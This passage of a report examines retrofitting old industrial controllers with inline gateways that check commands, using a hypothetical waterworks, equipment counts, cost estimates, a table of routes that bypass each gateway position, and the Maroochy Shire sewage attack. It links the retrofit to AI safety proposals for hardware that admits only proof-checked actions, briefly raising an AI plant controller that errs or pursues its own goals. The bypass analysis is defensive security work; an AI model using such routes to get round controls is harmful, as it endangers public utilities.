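# Retrofitting legacy industrial equipment with inline gateways that check commands

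## What the retrofit is and what it is meant to enforce

Factories, power grids and waterworks use small industrial computers to switch pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Many of these computers are old, and many will carry out any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. An inline gateway is a separate device that engineers install on the communication line in front of this equipment. It reads each message and either passes it on or blocks it, without any change to the old equipment.

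Plant owners who consider gateways mostly want to keep intruders from sending commands. Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, propose the stricter rule that dangerous machinery should act only on commands that come with a machine-checked mathematical proof of safety. They wrote the rule with new hardware in mind, but much of the machinery it would have to cover is already installed, and a gateway is the obvious way to try to apply the rule to it.

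### The control loop and its parts

The basic unit of industrial control is a loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that measure or change something physical, describes how it works. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, and the sensor then measures the result. Loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes.

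Many plants are controlled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that engineers can reprogram without rewiring anything. *SoK* (2024), a review of 133 papers on PLC security by López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, dates the first model to 1968 and describes how PLCs took over work previously done by panels of relays. A PLC repeats a fixed routine called the scan cycle: it reads its inputs, runs its control program once and writes the results to its outputs. A scan typically lasts several milliseconds and should always take about the same time. If it runs long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode. Extra code inside an old PLC lengthens every scan, which is one practical reason to put a new security check in a separate box.

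People reach the PLC through two kinds of computer. Operators use an operator station, a screen or panel that shows the state of the process and lets them start equipment or change set points. Engineers use an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer, to write the control program and load it into the PLC. The difference matters when checking traffic, because a false command from an operator station misuses the existing program, while a false upload from an engineering workstation replaces it.

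Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller with its own sensors and actuators. Its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit. According to NIST, these systems are found mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer ones exchange data with the control system. A safety instrumented system responds to the condition of the process, whatever the cause, while a gateway checks commands before the equipment acts on them.

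The last part is the link that carries the messages. A serial link is a direct line that carries characters one after another between devices, with no network addresses or routing. The first PLCs communicated over serial or analogue lines, and many PLCs still do. A routable protocol, such as the Internet Protocol (IP), puts addresses on its messages so that equipment along the way can forward them from one network to another. Modbus, an industrial protocol, has both serial and routable versions. GOOSE, a protocol for electrical substations, falls in between. It runs over Ethernet but uses no IP addresses, so its messages stay on the local network.

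Serial links often run outside a company's locked buildings. Water, gas and power companies control scattered sites from one centre, and the connection may be a telephone line, a cable, a fibre or a radio channel, which several sites share in some layouts. Such a line does not by itself let in messages from the internet, but it may cross miles of ground that the company does not guard.

### Why an old controller carries out any well-formed message

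A typical command on an older serial protocol contains the number of the device it is meant for, a code for the operation (read a value, write a value), the value itself, and a checksum that catches errors caused by electrical noise. The PLC confirms that the checksum is correct and the operation exists, then carries out the command. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, and anyone who knows the format can compute a correct checksum.

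This was originally a reasonable design. Control systems stood alone, ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware, and had few connections to anything else, so isolation protected them in place of passwords and signatures. Cheap Ethernet, IP and wireless equipment has since eroded that isolation, while the protocols have changed far less. In guidance published on 10 February 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that many owners still use protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks". An attacker can therefore impersonate a device or alter a message in transit, according to the CISA passage quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk. CISA drew on interviews with owners and operators, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), which calls the old protocols "insecure-by-design".

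Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years. Cost and the fear of interrupting service keep owners from adopting them, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. The fear is well founded because many industrial processes run continuously. Restarting a component to install an update can stop production, and an owner may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. An owner who cannot replace the equipment may still be able to wrap it by leaving the old protocol in place and adding a gateway that secures the traffic.

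### An example plant

This report uses a small waterworks as a running example. A pump lifts water into a storage tank. A level sensor on the tank reports the height of the water to an old PLC, which starts and stops the pump. Over a serial link, operators in a control room several miles away send the PLC commands to start the pump, stop it, or change the level at which it stops. The PLC's maker no longer issues updates for it, and the site has no safety instrumented system. Anyone who can put a message on the line can make the tank overflow, or stop the pump and let the town drain it, using the same messages that the operators send every day.

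### Three jobs for a box in the line

A bump in the wire is a device that sits in an existing communication line and requires no change to the equipment at either end. A gateway is a bump in the wire that can refuse to pass a message. Gateways differ widely in what they check, and people who disagree about whether gateways "work" are often talking about different checks.

One function of the retrofit is to confirm who sent a command, which usually takes two boxes, one at each end of the line. The box at the control room computes a short code from the message and a secret key and attaches it to the message. The box at the tank repeats the computation with its own copy of the key. If the codes match, it removes the code and passes the original message to the PLC. A stranger on the telephone line has no key, so a forged command to start the pump does not reach the PLC. The protection ends where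 the gateway's coverage ends, as Help Net Security points out. At the waterworks, the short cable between the box and the PLC remains unprotected. This check also does not stop malicious software that has taken over the control room computer, because its commands arrive with valid codes.

A gateway can instead check each command against a list of permitted kinds, which is the simplest form of command filtering. At the waterworks, it might allow "start", "stop" and a new stopping level between two fixed values, and refuse every attempt to load a new program over the line. The gateway needs no information about the tank to do this, and it will catch crude abuse even from a sender with the right key. However, a permitted command can be harmful at the wrong moment. Any sensible list includes "start", but starting the pump when the tank is full floods the site.

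The gateway's hardest job is to confirm that the physical effect of a command is safe. It needs the current water level, an estimate of how fast the pump raises it, and a limit on how high it may go. It can then block "start" when the tank is nearly full and pass the same message an hour later if the level has dropped. This check ignores who sent the command, so it blocks a genuine order from the chief operator that would flood the site and passes a forged order that does no harm. A designer would therefore normally want authentication as well.

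These distinctions matter more when an AI system runs the plant, because the system would hold valid keys and send permitted types of commands as part of its job. Only a check on the effects of those commands can help with the risk that the system itself might make mistakes or pursue its own goals.

### The proposal for hardware that checks proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from a similar idea about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. They observe that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so they would require a proof before a machine acts. A DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof that its product was safe, and a drone would not fly without a proof about its flight. The proof could be checked without trusting the AI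 that produced it.

Tegmark and Omohundro use several terms that are easy to confuse. A *provably compliant system* is any system, whether hardware, software or social, that provably meets a formal specification, which is a requirement written in exact mathematical language. *Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy such a specification. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis for narrow properties of programs, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it much further. A *provable contract* governs physical actions by having secure hardware check that an action complies with a formal specification before the action takes place. *Provably compliant hardware* is physical equipment that operates under a provable contract. *Provable meta-contracts* constrain how anyone may write or change the other contracts, for instance by fixing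 a voting procedure.

Tegmark and Omohundro list cryptographic signatures and proofs about code among the kinds of evidence a provable contract can check. Taken literally, the definition could therefore cover even a gateway that only authenticates, provided that its hardware was secure and its check provably correct. The specifications they have in mind are more ambitious because they concern harm.

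The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but checking one is quick and mechanical. *Provably safe systems* gives the example of the checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, which is about 300 lines of Python. People would write the specification and the checker, and an AI that nobody needs to trust would search for the proof. That search has become easier since 2023. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on AI-written code that comes with formal verification, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are for software, and applying the method to a pump adds a difficulty, because somebody has to write down how the water behaves.

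*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, covers that part of the problem more fully. It describes a wider family of approaches, and Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in a post also titled *Provably Safe AI*, place the 2023 proposal in that family. Every approach in the family has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, at best a proof, that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier must approve every output before it can affect the world.

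At the waterworks, the world model would describe how the level changes when the pump runs and when the town draws water. The specification would be that the water never rises above the brim, and the verifier would establish that a given command respects it. Few cases suit the method better. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" in general is very hard to formalise, but point out that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, and that people can build a world model by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable. Critics doubt that the method works far beyond such cases.

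Even here, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the model understates how fast the pump fills the tank, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state, since switching off a controller may itself be dangerous.

A proof may concern a program or a single command. The operating system can record that it has checked a program's proof, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect no lasting loss of speed. But a command to start the pump may be safe at one water level and unsafe at another, so the check has to be repeated for each command unless someone has proved in advance that every command the sender could issue is safe.

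### Whether a box can stand in for the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want critical infrastructure to be provably compliant hardware controlled by proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss legacy software as one of their examples, but they propose having an AI rewrite it in a formally verified form, which amounts to replacing it. Neither paper is about retrofitting. In a later reply to a critic, Omohundro wrote that the whole approach depends on designing systems so that their safety can be formally verified, and that he expects a difficult period in which older systems without such a design are vulnerable to attack. He thought the transition might bring great hardship and loss of life.

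The waterworks belongs to that period, as does every other site with an old PLC. The definition of a provable contract allows a box in front of an old actuator to stand in for hardware that checks proofs itself. It requires secure hardware that checks before the action happens, but the checker and the machine need not share a housing. Omohundro, in discussion of his 2024 post with Goldhaber, described provable contracts as "rather simple provable hardware", which sounds more like a small gateway than a rebuilt pumping station.

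The retrofit changes the claim that the proof can support. Tegmark and Omohundro want a machine for which a forbidden action is physically impossible. The pump at the waterworks remains an ordinary pump that runs whenever the PLC energises its motor, and the PLC's own program can do that without any message on the line. So a gateway could establish at most that no message passing through it will make the tank overflow, provided that the world model is right, the level reading is true, the PLC's program is the one the designers assumed, and nothing else can start the pump. Built-in hardware would also need a sound model and accurate sensors, but the retrofit adds the last two conditions.

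The gateway also adds a new hazard. If it can block a command to start the pump, a fault or a badly written rule can make it block a command to stop the pump. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

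## Counting the legacy equipment and its remaining life

Whether gateways will be needed for a few years or for a generation depends on how many other sites, like the waterworks, still run an old PLC, and nobody has published a good count. Trade associations count devices that use their own protocols, security companies count the devices they can find from the internet, and market researchers estimate the market's value. People quote all of these figures as the size of the problem, although the figures measure different things.

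### What the published totals count

The largest figures come from the groups that maintain industrial network standards. PROFIBUS is a digital line that connects a controller to its sensors and drives, and PROFINET is its Ethernet-based successor. PI, the association behind both, counts the devices connected to these networks, called nodes. Weber's *Strong Foundation, Clear Direction* gives PI's totals after the 2025 additions as 89.2 million PROFINET nodes and 71 million PROFIBUS nodes, with 18 million of the PROFIBUS nodes in process plants. PI also counts 31.5 million nodes for PROFIsafe, which carries safety signals such as emergency stops, and this figure is the closest thing to a published count of safety equipment.

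None of these figures is a count of PLCs. A node can be a PLC, a motor drive, a block of valves or a single sensor, and one PLC may control dozens of them. The PROFIsafe figure includes both safety controllers and the devices they supervise, and probably overlaps with the other two totals because PROFIsafe runs on top of both networks. The totals look like running sums of everything ever installed. Weber writes that a million new PROFIBUS devices in 2025 brought the total to 71 million, apparently without deducting any that owners scrapped. The number still working must be lower, but nobody has published by how much.

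Counts from different bodies also disagree. *Over 100 million nodes* (EtherCAT Technology Group, 2026) gives a total of 105.2 million nodes for EtherCAT, a rival Ethernet system that the group promotes. The group bases this total on the quantities that chip makers report, counting only a share of the chips that can run several protocols and leaving out modular input and output units. By that method, owners added 16.9 million EtherCAT nodes in 2025, compared with the 10.4 million that PI reports for PROFINET. Yet *Industrial network market shares report 2026* (Jansson, 2026) gives PROFINET 30% of new factory nodes and EtherCAT only 20%. Jansson works for HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, which bases its yearly estimate on internal data, market insights and industry input. Together, the PROFINET figures imply about 35 million new factory nodes a year, and the EtherCAT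 figures about 85 million. Part of the gap may come from EtherCAT nodes outside factories, but these totals are reliable only to within a factor of two or three.

Revenue figures don't help with counting legacy PLCs, partly because the estimates disagree. ABI Research's *PLC Hardware Revenue* (2023) put worldwide PLC sales at $17.3 billion in 2023, growing by 5.7% a year, which would make about $19 billion in 2025. A market report listed by the reseller GII values the 2025 market at $12.66 billion. Even if the estimates agreed, prices vary too much to convert revenue into a number of units. One small Siemens PLC of the 1980s sold for under £100 when the alternatives cost thousands.

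Equipment in electricity and water systems is less well documented than equipment in factories. Remote terminal units collect readings and pass on commands at unstaffed sites, and protective relays trip circuit breakers when they detect a fault. There seems to be no public worldwide total for either type of device, and no public register of the relays' ages, although individual utilities presumably know the age of their own. PI's figures include no separate total for drives.

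Counts of equipment visible on the internet are the easiest to obtain and the most misleading. A serial-to-IP converter is a small box that connects a serial line to an IP network so that staff can reach old equipment remotely. *Bridge:Break*, a study by the network security company Forescout, estimates that there are 10 million of them worldwide. That is plausible, since some makers have reported deploying millions, according to SecurityWeek. Forescout also found nearly 20,000 converters exposed online, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. If both numbers are right, an internet scan finds about one converter in 500. The scan shows how many converters are exposed, but those it misses may be connected to equally old equipment.

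### How long the equipment stays in service

Industrial systems typically have a planned life of up to 25 years, according to Frauenschläger and Mottok's *Problems and New Approaches for Crypto-Agility in Operational Technology*. Manufacturers' notices suggest that many controllers last longer than planned.

Siemens launched its S5 family of PLCs in the late 1970s and the successor, the S7, in 1994. It supported the S5 for another 26 years, ending spare parts and repairs on 30 September 2020, according to Siemens' *The end of an era for automation* (2020), which describes many S5 units as still in use, including some at Heinz's food plant in Wigan. Dave Pickles, who runs the engineering firm Capula, told Siemens that he still found S5s working in cabinets and expected to come across forgotten ones for years.

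Cross Company's *The PLC-5* dates the introduction of Rockwell Automation's PLC-5 controller to 1986 and reports that a great many are still running in the United States. Rockwell discontinued the controller in mid-2017. Lim's *What to Know About Navigating the End of RSLogix 5* (2025) gives 31 December 2025 as the last day Rockwell would sell new licences for RSLogix 5, the controller's programming software. Rockwell still answers technical questions about the software but no longer fixes faults in it, though PLC-5 owners still depend on it as the main program on their engineering workstations.

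Both product lines are already past the end of sale. The S7-300, which Siemens launched in about 1994, has only just reached that point, and it may matter more. Eichler, a dealer in spare parts, claims that users have installed it "millions of times worldwide", though a dealer has an interest in a large number and Siemens has not confirmed it. The schedule is firmer. Bień (2023), in *Rozpoczęcie fazy wycofywania systemów z rodziny SIMATIC S7-300/ET200M z oferty handlowej*, a letter to customers of Siemens in Poland, sets out these steps:

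- from 1 October 2023, Siemens began to phase the product out;
- until 1 October 2025, customers could still buy it new;
- after that date, Siemens offers only spare parts and repairs;
- from 1 October 2033, customers can no longer order anything.

An S7-300 owner can get parts from the manufacturer for about seven more years, and the history of the S5 suggests many units will run well beyond that.

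Current products are also becoming obsolete. On 1 November 2026, Siemens will start to phase out the first generation of its S7-1200, a smaller PLC that dates from 2009. Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1200* gives 31 October 2027 as the last day to order a new one and about 2036 as the end of spare parts. A plant that buys one next year for a 25-year job will be unable to get spare parts from Siemens for more than half of that time.

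Office computers have much shorter lives. Companies commonly replace them after about five years, and replacing one rarely stops anything else. Industrial PCs, which are ruggedised versions of the same machines, fall in between. Siemens (2025) supplies spare parts for them for five years after it announces a phase-out, or two to three years for some ranges, compared with ten years for the S7-300. A gateway is also a small computer with a processor, memory and software, so its parts and updates may run out long before the old PLC behind it wears out. The owner should expect to replace the gateway at least once.

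### What a gateway could attach to

The owner has to inspect each unit, because an engineer can't tell from the model name what kind of connection it has. Rockwell Automation lists separate manuals for PLC-5s with Ethernet and with ControlNet, one of its own industrial networks. The S7-300 needed an expansion module for Ethernet, as López-Morales and colleagues note, so two S7-300s may need different gateways.

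Ethernet is the easiest connection for a gateway because cheap standard hardware can read it. Jansson puts Ethernet at 79% of new factory nodes in 2026, up from 34% in 2015. There are 89.2 million PROFINET nodes and 105.2 million EtherCAT nodes, but many are recent and not all are legacy equipment. Even new equipment can lack protection. Frauenschläger and Mottok observe that standards bodies have been cautious about adding security to the fastest Ethernet protocols because the extra computation could disrupt their timing.

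Serial lines are harder to count. *SerialTap*, a description of a monitoring device for old serial equipment from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), puts the number of old serial devices that owners cannot replace at "millions", without a source. Forescout's 10 million converters are the nearest published figure, but it includes converters in shops and hospitals and misses serial lines without converters, such as the one at the waterworks. Factories are still installing new serial equipment. Modbus RTU, the serial form of Modbus, accounts for 3% of new factory nodes in Jansson's figures, or between 1 million and 2.5 million nodes a year based on the two estimates of the whole market above.

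A fieldbus is a shared digital line between a controller and the sensors and actuators around it. PROFIBUS is the largest, with 71 million nodes. Fieldbuses overlap with serial lines, since many use serial wiring and Jansson counts Modbus RTU as a fieldbus. Each fieldbus has its own message format and timing, so a gateway built for one does not work on another. The number of fieldbuses still being sold is shrinking, and the minor ones that Jansson groups together fell from 4% to 2% of new nodes in a year. In 2015, however, Ethernet and wireless were still the smaller part of the market in many plants, and a fieldbus installed that year with a 25-year life would stay until 2040. There is no reliable count of proprietary systems whose makers do not publish the message format.

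The last class is plain wiring, where the command is a voltage or a current. The best figure for it covers only the process industries and is seven years old. Control Global's *ARC Report Details Growth of FOUNDATION Fieldbus, HART, and WirelessHART* (2019) reports that ARC Advisory Group counted 78.9 million process field devices in service. The announcement was written by FieldComm Group, an industry association that promotes the technologies studied. Purely analogue devices made up 20.6% of the total, or about 16 million. Another 60.3%, about 48 million, used HART, which adds a digital signal to the pair of wires that carries the analogue current. In most HART installations the digital signal is used for settings and diagnostics, while the current still sets how far the valve opens. So in roughly four out of five process devices, the command that moves the equipment is a current, not a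 message. A gateway that reads messages cannot check that command, so it has to sit further up the loop or be replaced by a circuit that limits the current. No comparable count exists for the on-off wiring in factories or pumping stations.

The waterworks belongs to two of these classes, with a serial line into its PLC and plain wiring out to the pump.

### A rough bill for one fleet

The alternative to a gateway is replacing the equipment, and much of that work is rewiring. Siemens Energy's *PCS7 I/O upgrade ET200M migration* (2026) describes replacing the ET 200M, an input and output unit that Siemens is phasing out alongside the S7-300. Engineers change the mounting rail, check that every wire is long enough to reach the new unit, and move each wire to a new terminal. Siemens Energy recommends testing the loops afterward. Installing a gateway on the communication line requires none of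 this rewiring.

Suppose a water company has 100 sites like the waterworks and wants to authenticate commands to all of them. No public price list or survey covers such a project, so nearly every input below is an assumption that an owner should replace with a real quote.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old PLCs, each on its own serial line | 100 | Assumed |
| Gateways per PLC | 2 | One at each end of the line, as authentication normally requires |
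| Spare gateways | 20 | Assumed, one for every ten in use |
| Price of a gateway | $1,500 | Assumed |
| Labour per PLC | 24 hours | Assumed, for survey, set-up, fitting and testing |
| Labour rate | $100 an hour | Assumed |
| Lost output | $0 | Assumed, with all work inside a planned shutdown |

The 220 gateways cost $330,000 and the labour $240,000, a total of $570,000, or $5,700 per PLC. At $500 a gateway the total falls to $350,000, and at $5,000 it rises to $1.34 million. The weakest assumption is that no output is lost. An extra shutdown costing $5,700 per site would double the total, and an hour's stoppage at a large continuous plant could cost far more than $5,700. If gateways last ten years and the PLCs stay for twenty, the company has to fit them twice, at a combined cost of about $1.14 million at today's prices, before any maintenance.

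Applying the same $5,700 to each of Forescout's 10 million converters gives $57 billion, or a little over three years of worldwide PLC sales based on ABI Research's 2023 figure. Both numbers are reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

These costs cover only checking who sent a command. A gateway that also checks the effect of a command needs a model and a tested rule for each site. If that took 200 hours of engineering per site, again an assumption, it would add $2 million, far more than the price of the gateway hardware. A company with a hundred nearly identical tanks could reuse most of one model, but a chemical plant where each vessel behaves differently would have to repeat much of the work for each one.

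## Choosing where the gateway goes and which routes avoid it

In the estimate for 100 waterworks, both gateways sit on the serial line between the control room and the PLC because that line carries the operators' commands. A gateway checks only what passes through it, and other things can also start the pump, so a designer has to find the other routes to the pump before choosing a position.

### Tracing the routes back from the pump

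The simplest way to find the routes is to start at the actuator and work backwards. The waterworks pump runs when its contactor closes. A contactor is a heavy switch that an electric coil pulls shut whenever the coil receives a voltage. The PLC can supply that voltage through one of its outputs. So can a hand switch on the front of the motor cabinet, which technicians use to test the pump.

The next step is to identify what makes the PLC switch that output. Its program does so in response to the level sensor, the buttons on a local panel and commands from the control room. A false low reading from the level sensor can start the pump just as a command can, because the PLC starts the pump when the reading is low. An engineer with a laptop can also replace the program. López-Morales and colleagues list the openings on a typical PLC, including network ports, USB ports, memory card slots, and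 terminals for sensor and actuator wiring. Some PLCs accept new firmware, their built-in system software, from a memory card. A gateway cannot guard a card slot because there is no line to put it in.

Some routes avoid the pump. Anyone who opens the hand valve at the bottom of the tank can empty it without sending a signal.

Such a list is meant to test for what computer security calls complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder state the rule in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to normal running and also to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which in a plant are the times when technicians connect laptops and work switches by hand. They also advise suspicion of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A gateway that approves an operator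 once in the morning and then passes everything from that operator all day has this weakness.

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around an object, with a guard at its only door. Inside a computer, the wall is easy to build because the hardware sends every memory request through the circuit that checks it. In an old plant, nothing forces every command through the gateway, and the pump's coil responds to voltage from any source. The gateway may block forged commands on the serial line, but an intruder who can reach the programming port can bypass it. Guarding most of the routes therefore gives much less than most of the protection when the intruder can choose among them. It still helps if the remaining routes require someone to break into the building.

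NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a stricter version of the idea. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of that entry, describes a "reference monitor", a checking mechanism that must be tamperproof, always invoked (the same requirement as complete mediation), and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. None of NIST's baselines, the sets of controls it recommends as a starting point, includes this entry, and that is also true of the three for industrial systems. An owner can therefore meet a baseline without showing that no route bypasses the new gateway.

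### Four places to put the box

People and computers can send commands to an actuator along many paths, and gateways can check every command only if every path passes through at least one of them. The electrical paths converge near the actuator, so a gateway there intercepts more of them. However, the signal carries less information at that point, and placing gateways there takes more of them in a plant with many actuators.

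One gateway on the line between the control room and a PLC can read each operator command in full and filter it. Confirming who sent the command takes a second gateway on the same line. Neither arrangement checks anything that reaches the PLC by another route or any action the PLC's own program initiates.

A gateway here can also limit access more finely than the old equipment does. McLaughlin (2015), in *Blocking unsafe behaviors in control systems through static and dynamic policy enforcement*, observes that privilege in control systems is often all or nothing, with a single password giving most or all of it. A gateway can withhold some of those privileges by passing only the commands on a permitted list. Gowdanakatte (2023) presented a test-bed gateway that stood in front of a PLC and refused connections from devices whose identifiers were not on its list, a check that is useful only if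 outsiders cannot copy a listed identifier.

Where several sites share one channel, fitting a single gateway at the control-room end saves money and checks everything the control room sends. However, an intruder who joins the channel further along can reach every site without passing through the gateway.

A gateway between the engineering workstation and the PLC inspects new programs before the PLC receives them. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code*, by McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, describes one built on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The gateway intercepts all code sent to the PLC and rejects any program that breaks safety rules written by the plant's engineers. It can therefore stop a harmful program before it runs, which a gateway placed after the PLC cannot do.

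McLaughlin and colleagues list what their box cannot stop: forged sensor readings, a PLC whose firmware an attacker has altered, and an insider with physical access to the plant floor. The box also checks only programs, so it does not check an ordinary "start" command sent at the wrong moment. One box per PLC is enough if all programs arrive through one port. Otherwise, each port that accepts programs needs its own box, or someone has to close the extra ports.

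**PLC to actuator.** The strongest reason for placing the gateway beyond the PLC is that the PLC may be compromised. In *Distributed Just-Ahead-Of-Time Verification of Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures*, a project on checking control programs just before they run, Zonouz, Davis and colleagues altered the firmware of a commercial PLC connected to a test-bed power system. The PLC then sent harmful commands to the equipment while showing the operators normal readings. A gateway between the operators and the PLC would not have detected the harmful commands.

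Zonouz and colleagues suggest, but do not report building, a possible defence that uses a bump in the wire between the PLC and the plant to watch signals in both directions. It would check that each command meets safety requirements set by the plant's operators, and could also roughly check that commands make sense given the sensor readings. Because it would sit on the sensor wiring, it would see the readings before a corrupted PLC could falsify them.

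Two later papers develop a similar idea mathematically. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) argues for a separate "secure proxy" with no internet or USB connection, which would be safer than the PLC it guards because it does much less. The PLC runs the process and receives the upgrades, while the proxy only enforces a few properties based on the physics of the plant, so nobody needs to reconfigure the proxy while it is running. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (2020) gives each PLC in a network its own proxy, which looks only at that PLC's inputs and outputs. It considers malware that can forge messages between PLCs as well as commands to actuators.

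Using one proxy per PLC saves less than it seems to on an old installation with separate wires, because the box needs a channel for each sensor and actuator it checks. The box also can't identify who sent a command, since the command reaches the pump wiring only as a voltage, which is the same whether it came from the chief operator or an intruder. It also misses signals from any wire that joins the circuit beyond it, such as the one from the hand switch.

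The last position is **at the drive or valve** itself. At the waterworks, this means a device in series with the contactor coil, so that no signal can close the contactor unless the device allows it. Every electrical attempt to start the pump passes through it, including those from the hand switch, but it has no information about who made the attempt or why. This position needs one device per actuator, so a PLC with three communication ports and 24 actuators would need 24 devices here, compared with three to filter its ports.

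The box can be very simple, however. A float switch near the top of the tank, wired in series with the coil, stops the pump when the water reaches it. The switch has no software or port to attack. For a plant with one pump and one main hazard, this old kind of interlock does much of what a gateway that checks physical effects would do. It is inadequate when safety depends on several measurements at once, or when the hazard is the pump stopping.

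### The routes at the waterworks

The table assumes that the example plant's PLC has a spare network port and a second serial port with a backup radio link to the control room. It also assumes that technicians carry a handheld maintenance tool that can change the level sensor's settings, and that the box at the contactor uses its own float switch, separate from the level sensor. "Sees the effect" means that the box can react when an action through that route starts the pump, but cannot identify the cause.

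| Route | Box on the control-room line | Box on the programming port | Box on the PLC's sensor and pump wiring | Box at the pump contactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room command over the serial line | Sees the command | Misses it | Sees the effect | Sees the effect |
| Backup radio link | Misses it | Misses it | Sees the effect | Sees the effect |
| Local panel, with buttons wired to the PLC | Misses it | Misses it | Sees the effect | Sees the effect |
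| Programming port | Misses it | Sees the new program | Sees the effect | Sees the effect |
| Spare network port on the PLC | Misses it | Misses it | Sees the effect | Sees the effect |
| Handheld tool that changes the sensor's settings | Misses it | Misses it | Receives a false reading | Sees the effect |
| Hand switch wired directly to the contactor | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Sees the effect |
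| Hand valve that drains the tank | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A gateway on the control-room line, where most people would fit one first, covers one of the eight routes. A gateway on the PLC's wiring covers five, and one at the contactor covers all but the hand valve.

That does not make the contactor the right place for a single box. If an intruder sent repeated "stop" commands overnight and the tank drained, the float switch at the contactor would not help, because it only prevents the pump from running when the tank is full. A gateway pair on the serial line would refuse the forged commands. At this waterworks, it is probably sensible to install the pair on the line plus a simple device at the contactor. A third gateway at each of 100 sites would add $150,000 before labour and spares, at the $1,500 each assumed earlier. A plain float switch and relay should cost much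 less.

The company can close several other routes without a gateway. An engineer can switch off the spare network port, and the company can give up the radio link if it can tolerate losing contact when the main line fails. Otherwise the radio needs its own pair of gateways. A locked cabinet protects the programming port, the panel and the hand switch, but the lock, the cable and the box then need protection too. The handheld tool is the hardest route to close because the sensor may be some way from the cabinet and technicians have good reasons to use the tool.

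### Maroochy Shire

The sewerage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, is a well-documented example of an unguarded route. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss describe 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that took instructions by radio. Two monitoring computers supervised the network, and the stations also exchanged messages with one another, so each station could receive commands from many sources.

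Vitek Boden had been site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the system. He resigned in December 1999, and the council then declined to hire him. In early 2000 the system began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact. The staff first blamed faulty installation. The contractor reinstalled the system, but the faults continued, and the lack of any logging made the cause hard to find, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

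Boden was driving around the district with stolen radio equipment and a laptop, sending commands to the stations on at least 46 occasions, according to Abrams and Weiss. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Police stopped his car on 23 April 2000 and found the equipment inside. Idaho National Laboratory puts the cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000 for the contractor, and reports that the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

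A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss record his appeal as rejected, but the case history published by Queensland Judgments shows that the appeal court allowed it in part in May 2002, setting aside six of the convictions but leaving the sentence in place. In 2003, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

A gateway at the council's central computers would not have stopped Boden's commands, which reached the pumping stations by radio without passing through those computers. Authentication would have required a box at every station and at each of the two monitoring computers, about 144 in all. Without it, station numbers could be faked. The contractor's investigator noticed false messages sent under station 14's number, so he gave the real station a new number to make any further messages from "14" stand out. The intruder then began using a different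 number.

Even 144 gateways might not have stopped Boden. He had supervised the installation and had the contractor's equipment in his car, so he might well have had a valid key too. Authentication would have protected the stations only if the council had cancelled the old keys when he left and had known which devices were missing.

Maroochy also shows a limit of gateways that can only refuse commands. At the waterworks, the danger is a pump that runs too long, but in a sewer it is usually a pump that fails to run, because sewage keeps arriving. A gateway between the PLC and the pump cannot refuse a command that the PLC never sends, so it would have to start the pump itself to prevent an overflow. Some designs do take control. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* describes an earlier architecture in which a monitor watches each PLC and hands the process to a backup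 safety controller if the PLC misbehaves. The added equipment can then run machinery, so mistakes in it matter much more.

The council's staff found the extra route by investigating after the damage had started. An owner can also look for routes in advance by paying someone to try them. For Queensland's 2016–17 public audit, *Security of critical water infrastructure*, the auditors ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, at a selection of the organisations responsible for the state's water systems. They also checked whether the organisations could detect a breach and restore service. A penetration test can find a forgotten modem that is missing from every drawing.

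### Controllers that owners think are separate

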